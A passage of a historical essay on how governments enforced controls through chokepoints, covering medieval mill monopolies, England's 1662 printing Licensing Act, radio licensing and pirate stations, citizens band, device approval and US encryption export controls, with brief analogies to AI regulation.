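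Some towns had already weakened the duty in court. British History Online's *The ancient borough* describes a 1605 lawsuit over the Castle Mills in Leicester, which seems to have ended with a ruling that townspeople had to use the mills only when it was convenient.

At Bovey Tracey the duty became pointless before it was abolished. By the 1720s people could buy ready-ground meal in the market, so they had no grain to take to a mill. In 1732 the Exchequer upheld the duty to use the lord's mill but struck down his ban on meal from outside, and the lawsuits stopped. Braddick and Winter think something similar happened across much of England as large farms and grain dealers replaced small growers, and it was no longer worth suing to make a few households use the mill. In parts of the north, where the duty lasted longer, some communities paid more than £10,000 to buy it out in the nineteenth century.

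In August 1789 France's National Assembly declared the feudal system abolished but left many dues in place until peasants could buy them out. A law of March 1790 ended most *banalités* without compensation but exempted some that rested on an agreement, such as one in which the lord had given the community something in return. In July 1793 the National Convention abolished the remaining feudal dues without compensation.

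### A better mill that belonged to someone else

Everyone knew how to grind grain, so lords' advantage came from owning a machine that did it far better than anything a household could afford. A single new millstone for the Walsham windmill cost 46 shillings and 8 pence in 1446–47, which was more than two years' rent for the whole mill and enough to buy 23 of the more expensive hand mills in the Kent lists. A watermill also needed a stream, and lords often controlled the streams too. Most households would therefore have depended on somebody else's mill regardless of the law, much as users of a hosted AI model depend on somebody else's computers.

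The law mainly affected how much the lord could charge and how badly he could treat tenants before they went elsewhere. Tenants compared the toll and the wait at his mill with the alternatives. Using a rival mill meant paying its toll, walking further and risking the loss of the sack, while grinding at home took labour and risked the loss of the hand mill. The greater those risks, the higher the toll the lord could charge without losing customers.

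A slightly higher toll made little difference to a family grinding a bushel or two, but it could cost a baker like Prowse a year's rent. Rival millers competed for bakers' business. James Eastchurch, who owned the mills at nearby Chudleigh, lent money to bakers in Bovey Tracey and took his friends to drink at one baker's house so that the baker would keep bringing him grain.

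## Printing licences and a trade that policed itself

A lord's miller looked out for tenants who used rival mills because each of them cost him a toll. The London book trade did similar policing for the English Crown. UWM Libraries Special Collections' *Expiration of the Licensing Act* describes how Queen Mary and her husband, Philip of Spain, gave the Company of Stationers a monopoly on printing in 1557, as a remedy against "seditious and heretical books". The Company was a guild of 97 freemen from London and its suburbs, and its monopoly covered the kingdom except for a few places with special royal permission, such as the two universities. In return, its officers searched workshops for illegal presses and books.

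The Stationers had their own reasons to search. A member who entered a title in the Company's register gained the sole right to print it, so anyone who secretly printed the same book took sales from him. The Stationers also knew the workshops and the workmen, which few royal officials did.

### From guild monopoly to royal decree

Most printers gained little from the monopoly. By 1577 royal grants had given no more than ten stationers control of the most profitable books, such as Bibles, almanacs and school grammars, as Deazley recounts in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008). The others complained that about 175 printers were suffering. Their leader, John Wolfe, printed the protected books anyway and argued that anyone could print a lawful book, even against the Queen's command. He went to prison in 1582. Soon afterwards he admitted his error, and the Company took him in and gave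 him a share in the monopoly on the ABC and the catechism.

In 1586 the privileged stationers told the Privy Council that heresies and treasons would spread if every man could print, but not if "onlie knowne men" did. The Star Chamber, a royal court of councillors and judges, gave them most of what they wanted in a decree that June. Owners had to register their presses with the Stationers' Company, and nobody could set one up outside London, Oxford and Cambridge. The Company's officers could now seize an offender's press and type and have them melted, sawn up or battered at a forge.

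A second decree, in 1637, went further. It named the twenty master printers and four type founders allowed to work. Each printer had to sign a £300 bond, which he would forfeit if he printed anything unlicensed. Anyone else who set up a press faced the pillory and a whipping through the City of London. Rushworth gives the full text in *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*.

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and the controls collapsed with it. When Parliament restored licensing in 1643, the poet John Milton attacked it in *Areopagitica*. He proposed that printers should register their names and that courts should punish harmful books after publication. *Liberating the Press* (Kazan, 2023) shows that opponents of licensing reused Milton's arguments for the next fifty years, although Milton later worked as a licenser.

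### What the 1662 Act required

Charles II returned to the throne in 1660 and found that royal commands alone could not control the press. Parliament passed the Licensing Act in 1662, taking most of it from the 1637 decree. *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, available in full on British History Online, sets rules for nearly every stage of making and selling a book.

| What the rule acted on | What the Act required |
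|---|---|
| Texts | A licence before printing, and an entry in the Stationers' register |
| Printers | No new masters until deaths or departures brought the number down to twenty; a £300 bond from each |
| Presses | Two per master, or three for a past head of the Company; notice to the Company before anyone built a press or let a room for one |
| Workers | One to three apprentices per master, depending on his rank |
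| Type | Four master founders; notice to the Company before anyone cast, imported or bought type |
| Imports | Entry through London only, with a scholar and a stationer present when the packages were opened; no books in English |

Judges licensed law books, the secretaries of state licensed history and politics, and the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London licensed almost everything else. The licenser kept a copy of the manuscript so that the printer could not alter the text after approval.

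Accompanied by a constable, the Company's officers could search any house or shop in the book trade if they had some reason for suspicion. The king's messengers could do the same with a warrant from a secretary of state. A first offence barred a printer from his trade for three years, and a second barred him for life. *The stationers and the printing acts* (Treadwell, 2002) notes that the Act also contained favours for people who had lobbied for them. One clause exempted the stationer John Streater from the Act.

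The bond gave licensed printers a lot to lose, but it did not bind secret printers, who had never signed one. The cap on masters also made secret printing more tempting, because a trained workman could no longer hope to open his own shop. The Act attributed "secret Printing in corners" to a lack of regular work. It therefore required any master without a journeyman (a trained workman employed for wages) to hire one who asked for a job, and threatened journeymen who refused work with at least three months in prison.

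### Why type founders mattered

A good joiner and a smith could build a printing press, which was mostly a wooden frame with some ironwork. Type was much harder to make, because a printer needed thousands of small metal letters of exactly the same height. A founder cast them in moulds from patterns that a skilled engraver had cut by hand. The letters wore down with use, so a busy printer had to keep buying more.

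Early printers often cast their own type. *The Star Chamber Founders, and the London Polyglot* (2011) infers that most of them stopped sometime between 1586 and 1637, because the 1586 decree lists nearly every branch of the trade except founding, while the 1637 decree includes it. Once printers depended on specialists for their type, the authorities had a new legal chokepoint. They could watch four founders instead of searching London for hidden presses, and a founder who reported his customers might reveal a press that the searchers had missed. Because the rule applied to founders, it also reached printers who would never have applied for permission.

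The Company had already made Benjamin Sympson sign a £40 bond in 1597 not to cast or deliver type without telling its officers, and in 1622 it demanded similar bonds from the other founders. The repeated demands suggest that founders didn't always comply. Type also lasted for years, so a printer could sell or lend his old type, and a founder had no way of knowing what a customer would print with it.

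### L'Estrange and the trade's divided loyalties

Roger L'Estrange, a fierce royalist pamphleteer, thought Parliament had chosen the wrong enforcers. He argued in 1663 that printers and booksellers were the main source of the books they were supposed to suppress, so the Stationers were now required to search their own shops and "to Punish Themselves". According to Kazan, L'Estrange could point out that, despite the seditious literature published since the king's return, the authorities had prosecuted only one bookseller and fined none. Charles made him Surveyor of the Press that August. As Deazley explains in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008), his reward included the sole right to print news, which gave him a monopoly of his own to protect.

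The Stationers were also divided among themselves. Booksellers wanted plenty of printers because competition kept printing cheap, while printers wanted few. In 1663 the printers asked the king for a separate company and said that the Stationers cared more about pirated copies than about sedition. They were probably right. *Cum privilegio* (Nipps, 2014) describes an early search of Marmaduke Johnson's premises that ended in the removal of an almanac, which threatened the Company's monopoly on almanacs but hardly the government. Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers assumes that the third party has too little reason of its own to step in, but the Stationers had a strong reason to act against piracy and a weak one to act against sedition. Any scheme that lets an industry inspect itself carries a similar risk, including proposed licences for AI developers.

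L'Estrange relied on paid informers and pursued offenders hard enough to earn the nickname "Bloodhound of the Press". Nipps found dozens of arrest warrants issued to L'Estrange in the 1660s, and the authorities also went after shoemakers and fishmongers who sold books on the side. The bookseller Francis Smith said he had been a prisoner forty times in 24 years. Eighteen of those arrests came under general warrants, which did not have to give a specific cause. People sometimes fought back. When the Company's searchers entered Richard Janeway's house looking for illegal almanacs, he had them arrested for trespass.

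### Counting licences and printers

The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie examined 458 of the 491 items then known to survive from 1668 and found that only 52, or 11 per cent, carried a licence. Some items, such as official proclamations, did not need one, but most printers must still have ignored the rule. The Stationers' register for that year also had only 52 licensed books, which suggests to Kazan that the Company was registering unlicensed ones as well. As early as 1585, only 13 per cent of the works in the register had an official licenser's approval.

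Reading everything would have been an enormous job, since Nipps counts almost 1,500 surviving titles from the Act's first year. Licensers received no pay for the work, and one, Edmund Bohun, later complained of having to read for six or eight hours a day. Kazan concludes that the government never meant to license every book. A missing licence gave it an easy charge against a printer it disliked for other reasons, because it could convict him without persuading a jury that the book was seditious. Since nearly everyone broke the rule, officials could choose whom to punish.

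The cap of twenty master printers had more effect. London had sixty or seventy master printers in 1660 and 35 in 1668, though plague and the Great Fire of 1666 caused part of the fall. The 1668 total was still well above the cap, but the Act let existing masters stay in business, so the surplus does not prove that they were breaking the law. Kazan cites a figure of 50 presses in London in 1695. Twenty masters with two presses each could legally have run 40, and a few senior men could have a third. If the figure counts machines, the trade was fairly close to its legal limit. If it counts printing houses, as "presses" sometimes does, London had two and a half times as many as the cap allowed.

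The geographical limit was the most effective restriction. Kazan reports that nobody built a press outside London, Oxford, Cambridge and York until the Act expired in 1695, and that a printer was at work in Bristol within the month. Provincial towns evidently had enough customers and skill to support a press, so the law must have kept presses out until then. A new printing shop in a small town was also easier to notice than an unlicensed pamphlet, which looked much like a licensed one.

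### Secret presses and foreign printers

Secret printing required little more than a room, a press, some type and people who would keep quiet, all of which religious groups could supply. *The First Century of Quaker Printers* cites an estimate that Quakers issued more than 6,000 publications in the second half of the seventeenth century, or about 120 a year. Printers of risky works could leave their names off the title page or use someone else's. The Act banned both, and a printer who omitted his name could lose his press, but only if the searchers found it.

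Printing abroad was another way round the rules. In 1693 a group of independent printers and booksellers claimed that the Act had driven most of the trade to Holland, and that smugglers brought back books that the Stationers' monopolies had made too expensive in England. They wanted the Act changed, so they had reason to exaggerate. But James Harrington, who defended it, predicted that Dutch books would flood in if Parliament lifted the import rules. Both sides therefore thought the Dutch could compete with English printers.

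France faced this problem on a much larger scale. It kept censorship before publication until the Revolution of 1789, while publishers in Switzerland and the Dutch Republic printed French books for French readers. One of the best documented of these publishers is the Société typographique de Neuchâtel, a Swiss firm founded in 1769 near the French border. The historian Robert Darnton found in its letters that it could hire "insurers", who smuggled books over the mountains for a percentage of their value and paid compensation if officials seized them. This fee directly measures how much border enforcement added to the price. A fee of 15 per cent, for example, would make a forbidden book only about 15 per cent more expensive to import.

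French officials often tolerated printing they couldn't stop. They issued "tacit permissions" for books they didn't want to approve openly, many of which carried a false foreign address. After the *Encyclopédie* lost its royal privilege in 1759, its publishers kept printing it in Paris and in 1765 issued the last ten volumes of text with a false Neuchâtel address.

### The press without a licensing law, 1679 to 1685

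The English Act lapsed in 1679, when Parliament was fighting over whether to bar the king's Catholic brother, James, from the throne. James's opponents, the Whigs, depended on pamphlets to win public support and refused to renew the Act. There were 23 periodicals in print by March 1681 but only four by August 1684, although the Act was still not in force.

Charles had managed this mainly with trials, proclamations and newspapers of his own, including L'Estrange's *Observator*. He hadn't given up licensing altogether, since a proclamation in May 1680 ordered the suppression of all unlicensed newsbooks. Still, a determined government could evidently silence much of the political press without an Act of Parliament. Doing so was much harder, though, because officials had lost their power to search printing houses for work in progress and the Habeas Corpus Act of 1679 made it more difficult to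 hold printers without trial.

James became king in 1685 and had a friendly Parliament revive the Act. He then used it to suppress Protestant criticism while his own printer published Catholic books. After his overthrow in 1688, many people associated licensing with Catholic tyranny.

### How the Act ended

Licensing could also embarrass the government, because official approval made it share responsibility for what was printed. In 1693 Bohun approved a pamphlet arguing that William III and Mary II ruled by right of conquest. Both Houses of Parliament condemned the idea and ordered the hangman to burn the pamphlet, and Bohun lost his post.

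The Commons backed the Act by 99 votes to 80, and Parliament renewed it that year for only a short period. Some members of the House of Lords protested that it put learning at the mercy of a "mercenary, and perhaps ignorant, Licenser", created monopolies and exposed their own houses to searches. Kazan suspects the searches bothered them most.

The philosopher John Locke wrote a detailed critique of the Act in the winter of 1694–95 for his friend Edward Clarke, a member of the Commons. Locke thought people should be free to print whatever they could lawfully say, and answer for it afterwards. But more than half of the critique concerned the Stationers' monopoly on classical authors. They sold badly printed editions at "excessive rates" and kept out better ones from abroad. Locke found it absurd that anyone should own the works of writers who had died before printing existed, and suggested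 limiting a publisher's rights to perhaps 50 or 70 years after the author's death.

When the Lords tried to renew the Act in April 1695, Clarke presented the Commons' reasons for refusing, which closely followed Locke's on monopoly and restraint of trade. The Commons also objected to the searches of private houses and the vague ban on "offensive" books, and said the Act had "in no wise answered the end for which it was made". The Lords gave way, and the Act expired on 3 May.

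Deazley concludes from the Commons' list that practical complaints about the trade mattered more than any belief in free speech. Kazan agrees that the arguments were old, and argues that they succeeded in 1695 for two reasons. Parliament had turned against royal grants of monopoly, and the government, which now borrowed from the public through the Bank of England (founded in 1694), needed a press that investors could trust. The first reason fits the Commons' complaints well, but the second is more speculative, since the official *London Gazette* was already advertising the Bank while licensing was still in force.

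Parliament had not clearly decided to do without press controls, either. Clarke had introduced a milder bill to replace the Act, but it failed. Nine more press bills followed over the next fifteen years, and none passed the Commons.

### From approval to punishment

Printers quickly took advantage. Presses opened in Shrewsbury in 1696 and Exeter in 1698, and the number in London rose from 50 to 150 in ten years. Three new newspapers joined the *London Gazette* before the end of 1695, and by 1704 newspapers were selling 44,000 copies a week. Outside London there was one regular newspaper in 1702 and at least 40 by 1750, according to UWM Libraries Special Collections. But most books still came from London because it had more money, skilled workers and customers. The Act had held back local newspapers far more than local book publishing.

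The government could still punish printers after publication. In 1693 it had tried and executed William Anderton for treason because he printed pamphlets supporting the exiled James. No writer or printer had faced that charge in the previous thirty years. The usual charge in the eighteenth century was seditious libel, the crime of publishing something that brought the government into contempt. Truth was no defence, and until 1792 judges generally let juries decide only whether the defendant had published the words and what they referred to. Daniel Defoe stood in the pillory in 1703 for a satire on intolerant churchmen. A year later, in *An Essay on the Regulation of the Press*, he warned that a general stop to printing would "make Instruction Contraband". He was soon writing for the minister Robert Harley, who preferred to answer hostile newspapers with ones that supported the government.

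Bohun warned in 1693 that a dangerous book would do much of its harm before a court could punish its author. He was right about the delay, but checking every book beforehand took a lot of work. If 1 per cent of 1,500 titles a year were dangerous, a licenser would have to read all 1,500 to stop 15. A prosecutor could ignore the other 1,485, but could act only after the 15 had reached readers. Punishment after publication therefore suits harms that a society can absorb until the courts act, and it works only if the authorities can find the person responsible. For that reason, Milton and many later opponents of licensing wanted books to carry the names of their printers or authors.

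The Stationers had lost their legal protection against piracy when the Act ended, and they lobbied Parliament to restore that protection. Parliament responded with the copyright statute of 1710, which gave authors, or the publishers who bought their rights, fourteen years of protection for new books, and another fourteen if the author was still alive. Copyright owners now had to sue pirates themselves, while the Crown prosecuted sedition separately. Authors still had to enter their books in the Stationers' register, but they could choose who published them.

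## Radio licences and the policing of transmitters

An inspector can trace an unlicensed broadcast to its aerial by following the same signal that listeners receive. A secret printer in Restoration London was harder to find and could work for months in a back room, because nothing in a finished pamphlet showed where he had printed it.

A simple transmitter needs a circuit that oscillates at a chosen frequency, a way to vary the oscillation in step with a voice or a Morse key, an amplifier and an aerial. Amateurs were building transmitters at home before the First World War. Inspectors locate transmitters by *direction finding*. An inspector turns an aerial that is more sensitive in some directions than others until the signal is strongest or weakest. This gives a *bearing*, a line on which the transmitter should lie. A second bearing taken from another place crosses the first near the transmitter.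 A 2-degree error puts the inspector about 350 metres out at a distance of 10 kilometres but only 35 metres out at 1 kilometre, so inspectors take rough bearings from far away and then drive closer to take more.

Direction finding can locate a transmitter only while it is on. Someone who talks for ten seconds from a moving car is much harder to trace than a station that plays music from the same roof every evening. Receivers emit very little radio energy, so broadcasters are far easier to police than their listeners.

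Governments have usually justified licensing as a way to prevent interference. If two nearby stations use the same frequency, listeners may be unable to follow either. Unlike a hand mill, a transmitter can therefore harm strangers even when its owner doesn't intend to.

### A licence that officials could not refuse

The US Congress passed its first general radio law in August 1912, four months after the *Titanic* sank. The Radio Act of 1912 required a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor for any transmission that crossed state lines. Unlicensed operators risked a $500 fine and the loss of their apparatus. The Act reserved wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres for the government and gave distress signals priority. But a House committee compared the licences to the papers that merchant ships carried, and said the Secretary would have no discretion over who got one.

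The government's limited power to refuse radio licences became a problem when public broadcasting took off in the 1920s. In 1921 the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, refused a new licence to a telegraph company in New York because he could not find a wavelength for it that was free of interference. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923) that he could choose the wavelength likely to cause the least interference, but had to issue the licence.

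A second case, *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), took away most of the Secretary of Commerce's remaining power over broadcasting. Hoover's department had allowed the Zenith company's station near Chicago to broadcast for only two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. Zenith broadcast at other times and on a different wavelength. A federal judge in Illinois found for the company, holding that Congress had not authorised the Secretary to add restrictions of his own or given him any standard for dividing the hours between two stations.

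The Attorney General then advised that Hoover, as Secretary of Commerce, could not assign channels, fix hours or limit power. Stations still needed licences, but Hoover could no longer use them to prevent interference between stations. The court in *United States v. American* later described "a scramble for preferred channels". By the Supreme Court's count, almost 200 new stations went on the air between July 1926 and February 1927.

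Congress replaced the old law with the Radio Act on 23 February 1927. The Act set up a Federal Radio Commission, which could grant a licence if it found that this would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over the commission's work in 1934.

### Could owners have replaced the regulator?

In *The Federal Communications Commission*, the economist Ronald Coase (1959) argued that Congress had misunderstood the problem. Nearly everything people use is scarce, he pointed out, but the government does not normally decide who gets it. There would be chaos on land too if one person tried to grow wheat on a plot while another used it as a car park. The law prevents this by giving someone an exclusive right to use the land, which that person can then sell. Coase wanted the government to sell similar rights to frequencies.

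Coase also objected to treating interference as something to minimise. Suppose a taxi firm could earn $100 a night by using a frequency close to a music station's, and the interference would cost the station $60. A regulator who wanted to prevent interference would turn the firm down. If the station owned the right to a clear signal, the firm could pay it $80 for permission, and each would be $20 better off. Coase argued that a regulator could not know enough about every business and its customers to find all such bargains.

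In 1951 Leo Herzel, a law student, proposed selling frequencies. Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the FCC, objected that markets would work only if competition in electronics was close to perfect. Coase replied in his 1959 article that regulation had costs of its own and could also encourage monopoly, so an imperfect market might still be the better choice. Dale Hatfield and Phil Weiser later objected that radio rights are much harder to define than rights to land, because signals spill across boundaries and into neighbouring channels, and their strength varies with the time of day, the season and the height of the receiving aerial. In *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011) respond that regulators face the same problems. The FCC has often dealt with them by leaving channels empty, which is expensive.

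Coase's history has held up less well than his economics. Thomas Hazlett showed that lawmakers in the 1920s knew about property rights in radio and rejected them, as Moss and Fein (2003) recount in *Radio Regulation Revisited*. In 1926 an Illinois court had protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station by ordering a newer station to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from its frequency. Hazlett thinks the 1927 Act was a bargain in which established broadcasters accepted regulation in return for protection from newcomers, while politicians gained influence over broadcasting. Moss and Fein argue instead that lawmakers feared a few owners would control a powerful political medium. Hoover told Congress in 1924 that it was "inconceivable" that Americans would let radio fall under the control of any one group. Both motives could have influenced the law, which benefited the established stations regardless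 of what lawmakers intended.

The FCC began auctioning licences in July 1994, when it sold ten paging licences for $617 million. By the end of 2008 it had sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion, according to Hazlett and colleagues. The auctions support Coase's argument for selling licences, though buyers still don't own frequencies as fully as he proposed. Ownership wouldn't remove the need for policing, since someone would still have to find trespassers. But it gives the owner a reason to complain about them, much as a medieval miller had a reason to watch for tenants going to a rival mill.

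### Offshore stations and their suppliers

The BBC had a monopoly on broadcasting in Britain and played little pop music. In March 1964 Radio Caroline began broadcasting pop from a ship off Essex, just outside territorial waters, where everyone knew its location but the police couldn't go. According to a Gallup poll cited by the National Archives (2017), more than 6.25 million of the 19 million adults within range listened during its first three weeks. The figure comes from a public relations firm's note and may be too high, but the audience was plainly large.

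The government's main complaint was interference. Tony Benn, the minister responsible, told Parliament that a pirate station had helped block a lightship's urgent report for about 30 minutes in February 1965. The disc jockey Johnnie Walker later dismissed such claims as "government spin". Ministers considered jamming the stations, but this would have been costly, and the ships could have changed frequency.

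Parliament targeted the people on land who kept the stations running. The *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967* made it a crime to supply an offshore station with food, fuel, equipment, records or crew, to carry people to it, to advertise on it, or to publish its programme times. It also banned British subjects from working on the broadcasts. The maximum penalty was two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Listeners committed no offence under the Act.

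Most stations closed on or before 15 August 1967, the day the Act came into force. Peters (2014), in *Tracking (Im)mobilities at Sea*, puts the number at 13 out of 14 and attributes the closures to the law's existence, since nobody had yet enforced it. In July the minister had counted only eight stations off the United Kingdom (Hansard, 1967), so some of the 14 had probably closed earlier. Radio Caroline carried on from two ships until March 1968, when it ran out of money. By then listeners had a legal substitute in BBC Radio 1, which had launched in September 1967 and hired several of the pirates' disc jockeys.

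The law was much less effective against people who weren't trying to make money. When Caroline returned in 1974, a network of listeners helped run its supply boats. Many sailed from France, where supplying the ship was not a crime. British officials followed them in boats and helicopters, but could stop foreign vessels only in British waters. Peters found just one prosecution of a French national for supplying the ship between 1974 and 1980. The organiser of one supply run in 1977 was fined £500. In the 1980s officials stationed a boat within sight of the radio ship, which deterred suppliers but required keeping a crew at sea.

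The 1967 Act therefore worked mainly by deterring advertisers. A company selling soap or cigarettes in Britain had a lot to lose from a prosecution and could easily advertise elsewhere. The Act was less likely to deter a fan with a fishing boat, who had less to lose and cared more about the station.

### American pirates and uncollected fines

Pirate stations in the United States today mostly broadcast from rooftops and rented rooms within US jurisdiction. In January 2020, Congress passed the PIRATE Act, which raised the maximum fine to $100,000 a day and $2 million in total, and required the FCC to sweep the five worst-affected markets for pirate stations every year. By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised the limits to $122,661 a day and $2,453,218 in total.

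The FCC confirmed six fines totalling about $3.55 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The largest, $2.39 million against Fabrice Polynice of North Miami, came about 17 months after the FCC proposed it. The agency also proposed another ten fines totalling about $750,000.

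Three other operators settled for a total of $26,000. One of them, Jean Marius of Brockton, Massachusetts, agreed to pay $10,000 and stay off the air for twenty years. He will owe a further $587,775 if he breaks the agreement. Such terms make sense if an operator could never pay the full fine, because the threat of a large debt may keep him off the air even though the FCC would collect little of it.

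How much the FCC collects from the others is unknown. Radio World's *Pirate Letters Were Sent to 41 Properties Last Year* calculated that the agency had imposed about $5.5 million in fines between January 2021 and December 2024, and noted that it had not reported collecting any of them. The 2026 report gives no collection figure either. The higher limits may have added little deterrence, because a fine of $2 million is no worse than one of $20,000 for someone who can pay neither.

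Landlords usually have more to lose than the broadcasters, and the PIRATE Act lets the FCC fine those who knowingly allow a pirate station on their property. The FCC sent warnings about 41 properties in fiscal 2024 and 28 in fiscal 2025. The latest report lists no fine against a landlord. According to the same report, stations often stop broadcasting for a while and then return. A warning may still work if the landlord evicts the broadcaster, but the station may just move to another building.

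The FCC has had too few staff to enforce the PIRATE Act from the start. According to the FCC's *PIRATE Act Report to Congress 2022* (2022), the agency and the Congressional Budget Office both estimated that the Act would cost $11 million to implement, but Congress provided no money with it. By January 2026 the agency had hired six people under the Act, none of them in fiscal 2025. It has been equipping vehicles with direction-finding equipment, but it also needs staff to drive them and to build cases that will withstand challenge.

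### Citizens band and the end of individual licences

Citizens band, or CB, is a set of short-range channels that Americans use to talk to each other, often from vehicles. From 1958 the main CB service had 23 channels near 27 megahertz, and users needed a licence and a call sign. The licence was mainly a way for the FCC to know who was on the air, and it did not reserve a channel for anyone.

During the fuel shortage of 1973–74, truck drivers used CB radio to find petrol and warn each other about speed traps. Millions of others then bought sets. Many never applied for a licence and used nicknames instead of call signs, which made them harder to identify. The FCC cut the licence fee from $20 to $4 in 1975 and dropped it in 1977. It also let buyers transmit immediately on a temporary permit, with a call sign made from their initials and postcode. By the late 1970s it had issued more than ten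 million licences, but nobody could count the unlicensed users.

In 1982 Congress allowed the FCC to abolish individual CB licences, and the agency did so in 1983. By then the licences were expensive to process and gave the agency little information, because the people most likely to cause trouble were the least likely to have applied.

CB users still had to stay on the permitted channels, which now numbered 40, keep to low power and use an approved type of set. In 1978 the FCC had banned the sale of amplifiers for boosting CB signals. Some users bought them illegally or altered their sets to reach other frequencies, but most used whatever the shop sold them, and the FCC could regulate manufacturers much more easily than users.

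### Approving the device

Equipment approval extends this approach to nearly everything that transmits. Before a company can sell a new wireless device in the United States, a laboratory tests a sample for which frequencies it uses, how powerful it is and how much stray energy it gives off. If the design passes, the company can sell millions of copies, and the buyers need no permission. Like the rules on type founders in the 1662 Licensing Act, this lets officials watch a few suppliers instead of everyone who uses their products.

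It also makes possible *licence-free bands*, frequencies that anyone may use with an approved low-power device, provided it causes no harmful interference to licensed services and accepts any interference it receives. In 1985 the FCC opened several such bands to a new kind of radio that spreads its signal over many frequencies, and Wi-Fi later came to use them. Low power prevents much of the interference, because a router whose signal barely reaches the street seldom disrupts radios a kilometre away.

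ITIF's *Coase and WiFi* (2015) argues that Coase's reasoning supports licence-free bands as well as auctions. That seems right for home networks, since negotiating with every neighbour over a router would be a greater burden than the interference. The Benton Institute's *Ronald Coase and the radio spectrum* counters that licence-free bands work well for local links but have proved ineffective for wide-area services such as mobile phone networks, which depend on exclusive rights.

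Limits on a device fail if users can easily undo them. In 2016 the router maker TP-Link agreed to pay the FCC $200,000 because customers could make some of its routers exceed American power limits by changing a country setting.

### When there are too many people to catch

Inspectors can locate a transmitter by direction finding, but every visit, warning and hearing still takes time. Suppose an agency can punish 1,000 unlicensed users a year, and each of them loses $500. If there are 5,000 unlicensed users, each has a one-in-five chance of punishment and loses an average of $100 a year, so a licence at $20 a year is cheaper. If there are 5 million, the average loss is 10 cents, and hardly anyone would buy a licence just to avoid it. The average loss equals the licence fee at 25,000 unlicensed users and keeps falling as more people join them.

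Visibility therefore helps enforcement most when violators are few, stay in one place and have something to lose, as a commercial radio station does. Large AI data centres also fit this description, and their power use makes them hard to hide. The FCC could have hired more inspectors to preserve CB licensing, but the expense would have been hard to justify because the people who suffered most from a crowded CB channel were other CB users, many of whom had no licence either.

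## Export controls on encryption

The US government relied on companies to control encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It did the same with CB radio, which regulators found easier to control through manufacturers than through users. Americans could write, buy and use any encryption they liked at home. But until 2000, American companies, which dominated the world software market, generally needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad.

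### Software on the munitions list

Until the 1970s, hardly anyone except governments used encryption. Then businesses began to need it for their computer networks, and academic researchers invented public key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Vermeer recounts that NSA officials tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research. They also warned an engineering society that one of its symposia would break the rules on arms exports. After bad press and hearings in Congress, the NSA began talking to academics in 1979, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research.

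The government was stricter about products. It put nearly all encryption on the US Munitions List, along with weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that exporters had to register and apply to the State Department for a licence, with the NSA advising on the decision. Courts could not review a product's listing, and the department could refuse a licence even if foreign companies already sold an equivalent product. It generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could sometimes get stronger encryption.

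Showing controlled software or technical data to a foreigner inside the United States also counted as an export, now called a *deemed export*, so a researcher could break the law by discussing new work at an American conference.

### What 40, 56 and 128 bits mean

A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so there are 2^*n* possible keys. Each extra bit doubles the number. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try the keys one by one and will find the right one, on average, after trying half of them.

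| Key length | Possible keys | Average search at 88 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 4.7 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 61 billion billion years |

By 1995, 40-bit keys were already too short to be secure. That August, Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used 112 workstations to find the 40-bit key to a session of the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. Netscape replied that breaking one session would cost at least $10,000 in computing time.

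Five months later Andrew Twyman, an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did it in under eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. Khare (1996), in *More about last Netscape SSL cracking*, passed on a press release in which the computer's maker put the cost at $584. The maker spread the machine's price over three years and multiplied the daily cost by the 7.7 days an average search would take. A thief would have had to buy or borrow the whole machine, but could then have read about 140 sessions in those three years.

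The US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), adopted in 1977, had a 56-bit key. Officials maintained that multimillion-dollar computer networks would need months to break a DES message. To prove them wrong, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine with custom chips for less than $250,000. In July 1998 the machine found a DES key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. The previous record, set with tens of thousands of computers, was 39 days. According to Rambus, a chip technology company, most of the money went on research and design, so a second machine would have been cheaper. By January 1999 the machine and a worldwide team of volunteers had cut the time to nearly 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

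### PGP and the printed book

By then anyone who wanted a 128-bit key could get one free. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email. A Senate bill that year urged makers of communications systems to give the government access to their users' messages. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) recalls racing to publish PGP before such software became illegal. Copies spread abroad, and programmers around the world rewrote most of the code. One later version used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key.

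Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating Zimmermann for illegal export, though he maintained that he had not put PGP on the internet himself. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reported that prosecutors dropped the case that January. Zimmermann thought the investigation had made PGP more popular. Convicting him might have frightened other programmers, but it would not have removed the copies already abroad.

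The export rules restricted encryption *source code* on a disk but generally not in a printed book. Source code is the text programmers write, which a computer translates into instructions it can run. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and Zimmermann pointed out that readers could scan it back into a computer.

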